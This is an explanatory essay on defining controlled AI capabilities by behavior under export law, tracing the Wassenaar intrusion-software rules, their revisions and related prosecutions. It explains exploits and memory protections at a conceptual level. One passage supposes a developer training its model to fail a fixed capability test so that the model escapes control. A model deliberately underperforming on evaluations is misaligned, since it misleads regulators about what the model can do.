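# Defining Controlled AI Capabilities by Behavior: Can the Law Be Precise Enough to Enforce?

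## What does it mean to control an AI capability by defining its behavior?

Export controls are laws that forbid sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a government license. Governments wrote most of them for things with a fixed nature, such as a valve, an alloy or a rocket. In the last two years, they have begun to apply export controls and related restrictions to AI models, often because of what the models can do, such as finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. A law that picks out its target this way uses a behavioral definition, which identifies a thing by what it does or can do.

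A rule that defines a controlled AI capability by its behavior works only if company lawyers, officials and judges can all reach the same answer from its words. For example, a company's engineers might find in tests that their new model can write working attack code. The company wants to offer the model to a bank in another country, and one of the engineers who needs a copy is a foreign citizen. Before the bank first logs in, the company's lawyers have to decide whether either step requires a license. An official may ask the same question about the same model a year later, and a judge after that.

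### Exploits, models and what surrounds them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to break its security. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 100-character user name but never checks the name's length. A longer name spills into neighboring memory, which may hold the program's record of what to do next. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw. In this example, it is a "name" whose extra characters make the machine do something its owner did not allow. Attackers write exploits to get in, while defenders write them to prove that a flaw is real before asking anyone to spend a week fixing it, and the two groups can end up with the same file.

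An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that controls commercial exports, describes how such a program is trained. Developers feed it large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, called model weights, until the outputs improve. The weights are the part worth stealing because producing a new set takes a huge amount of computing, while a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used in training, is a rough measure of a model's size.

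Customers of the leading AI companies usually have no access to a model's weights. They send text over the internet and get text back. The developer puts safeguards in between: training that makes the model refuse some requests, filters, monitoring, and checks on who may have access. Developers and users can also add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. A model that answers once, from memory, may fail at a task that the same model can complete when given a debugger, a copy of the target program and five hundred tries.

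The question "Can this model write exploits?" has no single answer until someone states the setup. Testers have to choose a setup when they run a capability evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do on set tasks under stated conditions. They also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of bringing out the model's best performance. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability to which a law or company policy attaches a duty, a safeguard or a restriction.

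### Control lists and self-classification

A control list is an official list of goods, software and technology that nobody may export or transfer without a license. The American list for commercial products is the Commerce Control List, which mainly covers dual-use items. US law defines these as items with civilian uses and also "military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications" (quoted in Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). Other countries' lists look similar because governments draw them from shared agreements. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025), for instance, implements five such agreements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which exporting states agree on controls for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

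Each entry on the American list has a five-character number. In 5A002, the main entry for encryption, the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the A for equipment. Exporters classify their own products, and *Classify your item*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists three ways to do it: ask the manufacturer, compare the product with the entries themselves, or request an official classification. An AI developer is itself the manufacturer, so only the last two are available to it. A product that falls under the regulations but fits no entry is labeled EAR99, and its owner can export it without a license in most situations, with exceptions for restricted buyers, uses and destinations.

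A developer that went through these steps in the spring of 2026 would have found no working entry for its model. The only entry for model weights, 4E091, came from the 2025 framework and set its threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. The Commerce Department never enforced the framework and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, but did not formally do so until November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). In August 2026, the bureau's official glossary, *Definitions of Terms*, still referred readers to 4E091 for "model weights."

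The Bureau can also impose controls beyond the list by sending a company an is-informed letter, a confidential notice that named exports now need a license. The Commerce Department sent one to the AI company Anthropic on June 12, 2026, covering two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), no export control had previously applied to accessing these models. The order barred all foreign nationals from accessing them, including those inside the United States. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, though the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that letting someone send prompts to a model amounts to a release. The department lifted the restrictions on June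 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

A company that wrongly treats its model as uncontrolled can face prosecution. The June letter included a threat of criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Ignorance is a limited defense. Where an export rule depends on "knowledge", the Bureau of Industry and Security counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. A developer that declines to test its model because it suspects the model can attack software would be in a weak position under such a rule. A firm that wrongly treats a harmless product as controlled also loses money, because it waits for a license it doesn't need or keeps its own foreign staff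 away from their work.

### Three ways to define a controlled thing

Encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the right key can read it, is the standard example of a parameter definition, which identifies a thing by a measured technical property. For symmetric methods, in which the same key locks and unlocks the data, entry 5A002 sets the threshold at a key length of more than 56 bits. For methods that use two related keys, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* gives equivalent thresholds of more than 512 bits where security depends on factoring large numbers, as in the RSA method, and more than 112 bits for elliptic curves. Parity bits, which only help detect errors, do not count. An engineer can check a product against these thresholds from its documentation, and a prosecutor's expert will get the same number.

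A fixed numerical threshold becomes outdated as technology changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) had to extend mass-market treatment, a lighter regime for products on general sale, to encryption with keys above 64 bits, which had not qualified before. Ordinary phones and browsers now use 128 bits or more, so key length distinguishes almost no products from one another, and the exemptions determine which products are controlled. The Bureau's *Decontrol*, for example, sets out the conditions under which smart cards and electronic passports drop out of the encryption category. Officials also ask whether information security is a "primary function" of the product, which depends on what the product is for and can't be determined from its key length. The Bureau's guidance on this question even covers a car with a built-in mobile phone that uses encryption.

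Many export control entries define items by design purpose, covering only those "specially designed" for some end. The current American definition of that phrase took effect in October 2013, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). It first covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance that the entry describes, along with parts and software for use with listed goods. It then excludes parts and software that meet any of six conditions, for instance that the maker developed them as general-purpose products with no particular use in mind.

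The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates the first step with a garage door opener. One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A bomber could use the opener's coded signal to trigger a charge, but the entry does not cover the opener because its short range and simple coding do not fit the entry's description. The advantage of asking about purpose is that ordinary goods stay uncontrolled even when someone could misuse them. The drawback is that a maker can rely on the general-purpose release only if it has documents from the time of development, such as concept papers, marketing plans or contracts.

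A developer may set out to build a general coding assistant, document that purpose at every stage, and still end up with a model that writes exploits, because much of the skill used to repair a program also helps to break it. A test based on the developer's purpose could well exempt from control the model that worries the government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of "missiles" shows how a behavioral definition can succeed. It covers rockets and unmanned aircraft "capable of" delivering a payload of at least 500 kilograms to a range of at least 300 kilometers, regardless of their purpose or how their engines work. It expressly includes space launch vehicles, research rockets and target drones. The drafters also had to define "payload" at length, with separate lists of what counts for ballistic missiles, space launchers, sounding rockets, cruise missiles and other drones.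 This detail stops manufacturers from arguing that their products fall below the threshold. For example, a sounding rocket's recovery parachute counts toward the 500 kilograms if removing it wouldn't weaken the rocket's structure.

The same approach is attractive for AI because it targets the danger directly. A rule based on behavior would cover a small model that is good at attacking software and exclude an enormous one that can't do it. But engineers can calculate a rocket's range from its design, and kilograms and kilometers are standard units, whereas skill at writing exploits has no agreed unit and can be found only by testing. The closest term on the existing lists, "intrusion software", avoids part of this difficulty by combining behavior with design purpose. It covers programs that are specially designed or modified to evade detection or defeat protections, and that take or change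 data or run instructions supplied from outside.

### The six parts of a behavioral definition

A usable behavioral definition has to settle six things, each of which the drafters can write down or leave to later disputes.

| Part | An answer in existing export rules | What drafters must choose for an exploit-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Rockets and unmanned aircraft | The weights, the online service, or the model together with its scaffold |
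| Behavior | Delivering a payload over a distance | Finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit, or carrying out a whole attack |
| Conditions | Strength of an alloy at a stated temperature | Tools, number of attempts, human help, safeguards on or off |
| Level | 500 kilograms and 300 kilometers | How difficult the targets are and how often the model must succeed |
| Exclusions | Smart cards with restricted encryption | Defensive testing, teaching, research |
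| Who decides | The exporter, or the Bureau on request | The developer, a government laboratory or an outside tester |

Test conditions are the easiest part of a behavioral definition to overlook. In the Bureau's definition, a "superalloy" must last more than 1,000 hours under a stress of 400 megapascals and have a tensile strength above 850 megapascals, both at 649 °C or higher. Without the temperature, the strength figure would lose most of its meaning, since a metal that holds at room temperature can fail in a jet engine. A rule that covers models "capable of writing exploits" without stating test conditions has a similar gap. Two honest testers could report opposite results if one asked the public service a single question and the other spent a month with the weights, a good scaffold and no safeguards.

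A related difficulty is that a test result applies only to the item tested. Equipment can become "space-qualified" through testing, for example, but the Bureau of Industry and Security specifies that one item's success does not qualify others in the same production run or model series. AI developers constantly change their products through further training, new tools or different filters, so a definition has to specify which changes require a new test. Developers could not keep up with retesting after every change, but without any retesting the classification would soon be out of date.

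An is-informed letter can skip most of this work. The one to Anthropic named the two models it controlled, and the Commerce Department had plainly made itself the decision-maker. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses but, as the Harvard Law Review pointed out, did not explain which of those uses the models enabled. Anthropic knew that it needed a license, but a competitor with a similar model could learn very little from the letter about whether it needed one too.

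### The three demands of enforceability

The competitor's position raises the first requirement for any such definition, that the regulated party be able to classify its product in advance. Congress set a similar requirement when it said export rules must be "transparent, predictable, and timely", words that the Bureau of Industry and Security repeated in its 2025 framework. American courts address the same concern through the vagueness doctrine, under which a law is unconstitutional if it is too unclear to give fair notice or to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A developer's staff must be able to run the required test before release, at a cost they can bear, and get the same result an official would. Just Security makes a related complaint that one-off private directives leave the rest of the industry guessing what the threat is.

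The authority must also be able to prove a breach. With encryption, the product itself is the evidence, and its key length will be the same at trial as it was at shipment. A hosted model may have been withdrawn by then, or its safeguards may have changed. Even on the same model, a prompt can produce working code on one run and broken code on the next. Prosecutors would have to reconstruct the model version, the scaffold and the number of attempts. One possible remedy is to follow the "specially designed" rule, which requires the exporter to produce the records and denies the general-purpose release to an exporter who has none.

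Lastly, the rule must cover dangerous cases without covering ordinary work. In a passage that the Bureau of Industry and Security quotes, the export control statute likewise says that controls should focus on core technologies "capable of being used to pose a serious national security threat". For exploits this is the hardest demand to meet, because a bank's security team and a criminal group may type the same request and want the same output. A low threshold would impose a license requirement on the tools defenders use to find flaws before attackers do, while a high one might miss a modest model that becomes dangerous once somebody adds a better scaffold.

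Meeting one demand can make another harder to meet. Suppose a regulator publishes a fixed test in which a model gets ten attempts to break into each of forty programs with known flaws, and any model that breaks into more than half is controlled. Developers can classify their models, and prosecutors can repeat the test in court. But a developer can also train its model to fail on those forty programs. Even an honest developer's model may escape control because it breaks into only nineteen of them, although it can also break into every hospital network that runs a certain program outside the test.

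## Why did the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software catch ordinary security work, and did the repairs help?

In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added items related to "intrusion software" to their shared export control list, defining the term largely by what the software does. Within two years, security researchers and large technology companies warned that the wording covered much of their ordinary work. The members revised the entries in 2017, and the United States adopted them only in October 2021. The episode is useful to anyone drafting a rule for exploit-writing models because officials, lawyers and engineers applied the same text to the same tools and often disagreed about what it covered.

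### Spyware sales and the 2013 additions

The Wassenaar Arrangement is not based on a treaty. Its 42 member states agree on list changes by consensus at a meeting each December. EFF (2015), an American digital-rights group, pointed out that the changes take effect only through each member's own law. Some countries have to amend their law every time, while others, such as Israel, refer in their law to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", so new entries apply at once, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. EU countries began to apply the 2013 additions at the start of 2015.

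Two surveillance scandals led to the additions. A French company, Amesys, had supplied Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with Eagle, a system for monitoring internet traffic, and the French government later backed a control on such systems. Britain led the work on spyware. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) traces the British effort to products such as FinFisher, which lets police or intelligence services secretly take data from a target's computer. FinFisher's users had allegedly targeted about 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians.

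Omanovic (2013) reported in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology* that the original British proposal used the phrase "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". The drafters had a small group of commercial products in mind, but they described those products by techniques that many other programs also use.

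### The definition, clause by clause

Software has to pass two tests to count as intrusion software. The first is that someone must have "specially designed" or modified it for one of two ends, to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures" or to escape notice by "monitoring tools", according to the text the United States reproduced in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Monitoring tools include antivirus programs, firewalls and systems that watch for intruders. The notes list Data Execution Prevention, Address Space Layout Randomization and sandboxing as examples of protective countermeasures.

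All three hinder an attack like the oversized user name described earlier. Data Execution Prevention marks the memory that holds the name as data, so the processor will not run any instructions hidden there. Address Space Layout Randomization loads the parts of a program at random places in memory, so the attacker has to guess which address to send the processor to. Sandboxing limits what a program can reach, so an attacker who takes it over gains little else. Ordinary phones and computers have all three protections, and an exploit that works on them usually has to defeat at least one. The clause therefore describes most serious exploits, whoever wrote them.

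The definition overlaps with defensive research more than it might seem to. Bratus (2015), a computer security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the Commerce Department that software makers give low priority to flaws that standard protections already block. They most value findings about flaws that someone can still exploit reliably despite those protections, and the definition singles out these findings.

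The software must also extract data from a device, modify system or user data, or modify "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the program runs instructions from outside. The standard execution path is the sequence of steps that a program normally follows, and the oversized name diverts it. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security…*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued that antivirus products, remote management software and operating systems also change execution paths. They compared the technique to a carpenter's saw or hammer.

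Neither test mentions permission, so the definition treats a tester hired by a bank the same as a thief robbing it. The words "specially designed" don't separate them either, because the tester's program is also designed to defeat protections. The drafters' notes exclude some innocent products by name, but only the kinds the drafters thought of: debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), software that enforces copyright restrictions, and software for tracking or recovering a device.

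The definition may also miss some of the most harmful software. In its 2015 guidance, which Bratus quotes, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the definition did not cover malware designed to damage or destroy systems. That reading is odd, since deleting someone's files would seem to modify "user data". An official and a prosecutor might therefore disagree about whether the definition covers a program that wipes a hospital's records.

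### Controlling the launcher and leaving the exploit free

The Wassenaar members used the definition of intrusion software to control related systems, software and technology, but did not put intrusion software itself on the control list. In the 2013 text, the main entries, which have the American numbers 4A005 (systems and equipment) and 4D004 (software), covered items "specially designed" or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Another entry, 4E001.c, covered technology for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use something, so an email or a conversation can be a controlled export.

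British officials told Privacy International that the control has a two-step structure because a direct control on intrusion software would have made it harder for researchers to exchange malware samples. A direct control might also have required a license from anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop.

The structure suits a product like FinFisher. Its customers get a way to control infected machines and several ways to infect them, including USB sticks, fake websites and fake software updates. The program installed on the victim's computer is only part of the purchase, so a license requirement on the rest covers the sale.

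It suits research much less well. Researchers exchange samples, but according to Bratus and colleagues, they make progress by exchanging the methods and tools that produce them. One promising line of work at the time was automatic exploit generation, in which a program finds a flaw and writes a working exploit to prove that the flaw deserves attention. The 2013 text controlled the program that wrote the exploit but not the exploit itself. Governments worry about much the same ability in AI models, although there is a separate difficulty in deciding whether a general-purpose model was "specially designed" for the task.

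The line between an exploit and a tool is also unclear. A toolkit may be little more than a folder of exploits with a few simple scripts to customize them. Bratus pointed out that such a collection would need a license even though none of the exploits in it would.

### Ordinary tools under the 2013 text

The results for common items varied a good deal, even among things that a security team might use on the same afternoon.

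| Item | What brings it close to the control or inside it | What releases it |
|---|---|---|
| Debugger, which pauses a program and can change its next step | It alters the execution path | A note excludes debuggers by name |
| Third-party patching tool, which replaces faulty code in another company's program | It alters the execution path and may have to get past protections | No note; the exporter must argue that the tool does not "defeat" a protection |
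| Commercial penetration-testing product, which attacks a client's network to find weak points | It generates and delivers intrusion software | No specific note |
| Open-source penetration-testing product | The same functions | The general exclusion for software "in the public domain" |
| Exploit code in a private bug report | It meets the definition of intrusion software | The list does not include intrusion software itself |
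| Explanation of the exploit in the same report | It may be technology for developing intrusion software | Only an intention to publish it |

Patching tools were a disputed case. BlackIce, an early firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path, and Microsoft's Detours library is designed to intercept and redirect running programs. Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015) added the examples of the Chrome browser, which updates itself in the background, and tools that repair a server without shutting it down. These repair tools have to search memory for the code they replace, which both extracts data and defeats address randomization.

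The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that automatic updaters might interact with protections but did not defeat them. This is a sensible outcome for Chrome, but it relies on reading "defeat" as "get past without permission", a condition that is not in the text. Bratus raised the harder example of tools that update old industrial software that its maker no longer supports. Such a tool has to bypass the checks the maker put in to stop anyone from altering the program. If a power station runs the software, its owner wants the update but the maker never agreed to it, so an exporter would have to guess whose permission counted.

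The exemption for publication favored researchers who planned to disclose a flaw publicly over those who reported it privately. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a foreign company's product and sends the company an exploit, with two pages on why it works and what similar flaws may exist. Under the Bureau's 2015 guidance, the exploit needed no license, but the two pages might need one unless the researcher expected them to become public. Bratus objected that a company with only the exploit may block that one example and leave the underlying flaw in place. He also noted that makers of industrial control systems often can't fix a flaw quickly and have good reason to keep it secret.

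The definition was meant to cover commercial penetration-testing software. Briefing slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement list it as an example of a controlled item, next to a malware toolkit for law enforcement. The slides list malware samples, open-source testing software and bug bounty reports (reports for which a company pays a reward) as uncontrolled. The American guidance was stricter about bug bounty reports, since the explanation in a private report could still be controlled.

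### The American proposal of 2015

The United States proposed its version in May 2015, and it was stricter than the Wassenaar text required. It called for a license for exports to every country except Canada and removed almost all of the usual license exceptions, including the one for mass-market software. It covered penetration-testing products and treated "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. License applications for products with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities" would be subject to a presumption of denial. A rootkit is software that hides itself deep in a system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the defenders don't yet know about.

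The proposal did not define "zero-day" or "rootkit". Bratus argued that whether something is a zero-day depends on who knows about the flaw, which nobody can determine by examining the code. Any new research result is a zero-day to somebody. He also observed that antivirus programs, including Kaspersky's, had used rootkit techniques to monitor the computers they protect. The Bureau answered that a product containing a rootkit or a zero-day exploit is "presumed to be offensive by design". That presumption would have applied to some products people buy for defense.

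Officials expected modest effects. Most of the products they had in mind used encryption, so the encryption rules already covered them, and the Bureau planned to issue broad licenses. But the Bureau admitted in its notice that it did not know the impact, and it asked companies to estimate how many applications they would have to file.

Martin and Willis (2015) responded for Google that the company would need thousands of licenses, maybe tens of thousands, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, code reviews, bug trackers and even face-to-face conversations, any of which could contain controlled technology. Cisco (2015), which makes network equipment, objected that its security work depended on teams in several countries and on attackers' techniques. EFF complained that researchers use the same tools to prove an academic point as to develop an exploit for sale, and that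 only the price distinguishes the two.

These were interested parties, and Google's estimate assumed a wide reading of the rule. Still, the Bureau confirmed some of the worst predictions when it answered that the rule had no exception for transfers within a company and that exploit toolkits shared among defenders would need licenses. Iván Arce, a co-founder of the security firm Core Security, gave Bratus an example of what might happen. A foreign branch of an American company wants to check 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw, using testing software that headquarters has already bought. The branch would have to wait for an export license, possibly for weeks, while attackers could use the flaw.

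To protect research, the Bureau said it would not control information on how to find a vulnerability, what causes it or how to test it. It would control information "required for" developing intrusion software, such as the technical data needed to make an exploit that reliably defeats protections. Bratus thought this distinction would fail, because understanding the cause of a new flaw in enough detail is what allows someone to exploit it. He compared this with algebra, where anyone who understands the quadratic formula can solve quadratic equations. Martin and Willis also doubted the Bureau's assurance, and said that information about a vulnerability's causes could sometimes be controlled. If Google's export lawyers and the responsible agency could not agree on whether a bug description was controlled, a small security firm had little chance of classifying one in advance.

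A second behavioral entry in the same proposal attracted far fewer comments. It covered systems for monitoring internet traffic, such as the one Amesys sold to Libya, and privacy advocates reported that American officials expected it to affect only five or six systems. The entry applies only to systems that perform every listed function. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), such a system taps a network that carries the data of a whole city or country, extracts large amounts of data, searches it for personal information and maps the relationships between users. The Bureau deliberately gave no precise technical figure for the size of the network, and the entry didn't need one because nothing in a normal company's server room comes close to doing all of this. The intrusion software definition, by contrast, requires only two features, and ordinary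 tools often have both.

### The narrower British reading

British officials had been applying the intrusion software entries for months when the American proposal appeared, and had caused far less disruption. They told Privacy International that they did not require licenses for zero-day exploits, vulnerability reports or tools that unlock iPhones. They also did not control vulnerability scanners or fuzzers, which feed a program large amounts of odd input until it fails. American officials assured the group that they did not intend to restrict research into exploits or even the sale of them.

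Privacy International concluded that much of the American press coverage was wrong about the controls, which the group read as aimed at the systems that create, deliver and direct spyware. It blamed the alarm partly on the proposal for neglecting Wassenaar's general exemptions for public software and basic research. But the group had warned in 2013 that governments could misread the text. Just Security also warned early on that the language did not clearly separate FinFisher from rootkits, vulnerability information and automatic updaters. Vupen, a French company that sold exploits to governments, said that all exploits now needed a license, but never explained why.

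The British experience is good evidence that the definition did not have to cripple security research, but weaker evidence that the definition was clear. British officials got reasonable results because they remembered what the drafters had wanted and read the text accordingly. A developer elsewhere had only the text, and a court might give little weight to what an official had written to a campaign group. The same text supported a light regime in Britain and, in another country, a proposal that might have required a single company to obtain tens of thousands of licenses.

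The American proposal never became law. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the Commerce Department withdrew it after receiving many hostile comments, and members of the House oversight committee then criticized the department's approach. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would ask the other Wassenaar members to remove the intrusion software controls altogether. After two years of negotiation, the United States got a set of amendments instead.

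### What the amendments of 2017 changed

In 2014, Bratus and colleagues had proposed a more radical solution, which was to stop controlling intrusion software and instead control "exfiltration software", meaning roughly software designed to transmit data without the informed permission of the data's creator or of a user or administrator of the computer. Spyware has to send data back to whoever is doing the surveillance, so the definition would still cover it, but it would not cover a debugger or an exploit that only opens a calculator. However, the definition deals with only one kind of harm, and would miss an exploit that takes over a water plant's pumps without transmitting anyone's data.

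The Wassenaar members kept the definition of intrusion software and changed the entries that depend on it. The Federal Register (2021) describes three significant changes. One is that the entries for hardware and software now refer to the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of operating it and communicating with it. That should exempt sandboxes, the isolated test environments in which antivirus companies run captured malware to see what it does. Bratus had complained that sandboxes were systems specially designed to communicate with intrusion software. Another change is a new note that excludes products limited to basic software updates and upgrades, which settles the argument over ordinary updaters.

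The most useful change was a note on technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes to 2017 Lists* records new definitions of "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response", and information exchanged for either purpose is no longer controlled. The recipient must be a person or organization responsible for "conducting or coordinating remediation", such as the maker of the faulty product. A researcher can now send a foreign company an explanation of a flaw in its product, even if the researcher doesn't plan to publish it. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the revision, told CyberScoop that people doing disclosure and incident response would no longer have to worry about needing a license.

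The note applies only to the technology entry, not the software entry, so it does not help penetration-testing products. It also covers only two activities, although security specialists share information for other reasons, such as teaching a course. In effect, the members protected defensive research by listing its most important transactions, without trying to describe how a defensive exploit differs from an offensive one.

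### The American rule of 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the amended entries in October 2021, more than six years after its first attempt drew almost 300 comments. It planned to start enforcing them on January 19, 2022, but postponed that date a week beforehand in *Information Security Controls* (2022). The rule came with a new license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets a company that meets the stated conditions export a controlled item without applying for a license.

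Under the ACE license exception, whether a firm can export a product without a license depends on the buyer, the destination and sometimes the purpose, as well as the product's classification. Suppose an American firm sells a penetration-testing program that has no encryption features and falls under 4D004. It can sell the program without a license to a German ministry. It can also sell it to a private bank in China, because banks, insurers, hospitals and foreign subsidiaries of American companies get favorable treatment. It can't use the exception to sell the same program to a Chinese carmaker, unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and it generally can't use it for a Chinese government agency. ACE excludes all sales to sanctioned countries such as Iran.

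Under the last condition, ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system "without authorization by the owner, operator or administrator". This adds a test of permission, which the 2013 definition lacks. The rule puts the test in the license exception because an exporter can ask a customer about authorization but can't determine it from the code.

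ACE addresses several of the complaints from 2015. A company can send its testing software to its own foreign branches. Its foreign engineers in the United States can generally work on controlled items too, because ACE's restriction on private recipients doesn't apply to releases to foreigners within the country, though its restriction on governments does. But classification now takes longer. Google had asked for a simple flowchart in 2015, and the Bureau's 2022 guidance addressed 34 questions. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), a law firm's analysis, described the exception as "highly fact-specific" and likely to be useful only for a narrow set of exports.

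The Bureau's guidance limits what the behavioral definition can do. The Bureau confirmed that 4D004 does not cover an unpublished, working exploit, though military exploits may fall under the separate munitions list. It also treats programs that are both intrusion software and tools for controlling other intrusion software as intrusion software, which leaves them outside the entry too. A stealthy program that commands other malware may therefore escape a control that applies to an office console with the same functions.

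The other feature is that encryption rules take priority. If a product contains certain controlled encryption functions that still work, exporters must classify it under the encryption entries and can ignore the cybersecurity ones. Commercial penetration-testing products often have such functions, so for many of them a measured property such as key length still decides the classification, and exporters don't have to apply the definition of intrusion software. The Bureau could reasonably predict that the new rule would have a minimal effect, partly because an older definition based on measured parameters already covered many of these products.

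### Europe's definition of cyber-surveillance

When the European Union rewrote its export law in Regulation 2021/821, it kept the Wassenaar entries on its list and added a broader category of "cyber-surveillance items". These are dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems.

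The definition focuses on the purpose that had worried governments in 2013. A penetration-testing product exists to examine a network, so it should fall outside the definition, as should a patching tool. FinFisher would be covered however its engineers had built it. But the definition does not cover attacks with other aims, such as sabotage or theft of money, and it relies on design purpose, which raises problems of evidence.

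The regulation requires a license for unlisted items when the authorities inform the exporter that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such an intended use through its own checks must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license. This works much like the American is-informed letter and gives other companies just as little warning.

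Governments have shown little sign of reopening the 2013 text since then. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions changes to several entries, including those on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, but does not mention intrusion software. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) also reported EU additions on chipmaking, advanced computing and materials, and the British plans in Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) name the same fields.

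Another joint repair would also be hard. Wassenaar decisions need consensus, Russia is a member, and the European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behavior since its attack on Ukraine for the difficulty of reaching agreement in the export control groups. In November 2025 the EU responded by adding items to its control list that those groups had not formally adopted, which it had never done before, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A new entry for AI-generated exploits would probably start the same way, with a few governments acting together or alone.

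### Licenses, prosecutions and the cases that other laws handled

The 2013 entries did bring spyware companies into the licensing system. By 2015 the Italian company Hacking Team said it was complying, and German authorities confirmed they had received applications to export spyware. In 2016 Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general permission to sell outside the EU, so the company had to seek approval for individual countries. These products were easy to classify without a subtle reading of "execution path", because the sellers advertised them to police forces as a way to get into suspects' devices unnoticed.

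In May 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with deliberately violating the license requirements for dual-use goods, alleging that the group had sold its spyware to Turkish intelligence without a license. The charges are the clearest example of the 2013 controls serving their original purpose, but they came more than eight years after the controls took effect in Europe, when the company was already insolvent. The case depended more on proving who had sold what to whom than on a disputed definition.

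Israel treated Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, as a controlled export and licensed its sale to foreign governments, some of which used it against journalists, activists and officials. A definition can determine which exports need a license, but it can't stop a government from granting one. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group on its Entity List, which names foreign companies and requires a license for exports to them. The listing restricted NSO's access to American technology because of how its customers had behaved. Officials did not have to show that Pegasus met any technical description, and NSO's own exports remained under Israeli control.

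The case of Peter Williams is closer to the exploit trade that worries governments today. Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the American defense contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the United States and its allies. Over about three years he took at least eight exploit components from the company and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets.

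Prosecutors may also have had export charges available, particularly under the munitions list, but a guilty plea often reflects the offense that is easiest to prove, and trade secret theft was certainly easier. The government had to show that the files were valuable, that the company had kept them secret and that Williams had taken them. It did not have to show that the code defeated a protective countermeasure, or determine whether a component was an exploit or a tool for delivering one. That distinction would have mattered a great deal under the Commerce Department's cybersecurity entries, which do not control an exploit on its own. Because the trade secret charge depended on the exploits belonging to someone else, it would not have been available against a seller who had written them himself or had an AI model write them.

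## How do rules on dangerous biology define experiments by their results?

The Wassenaar drafters could describe existing software, but American rules on dangerous biology have to classify experiments before anyone carries them out, because a review that begins after a more contagious virus exists is too late. A scientist who wants federal money therefore has to predict what an experiment will produce, and that prediction determines which rules apply. The government has rewritten those rules several times since 2012, most recently in July 2026, and has struggled each time to say how likely a dangerous result must be for them to apply.

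### Lists of germs and lists of effects

The simplest approach is to list germs by name. The American select agent regulations cover several dozen viruses, bacteria and toxins, including those behind anthrax, plague and Ebola. *DURC Agents and Experiments*, a guide from the Medical University of South Carolina, also lists threats to farming such as rinderpest virus, which kills cattle. A laboratory that wants to keep a select agent must register with the government, and its staff must pass a security check. Anyone who knowingly keeps one without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

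A laboratory can identify a germ from a sample, so a list of named germs works much like a parameter definition. In 2003, a Texas jury convicted Thomas Butler, a plague researcher, on charges that included sending plague samples to Tanzania without an export license. The lawyers argued about permits and what Butler knew, but they did not have to argue about how dangerous the samples were.

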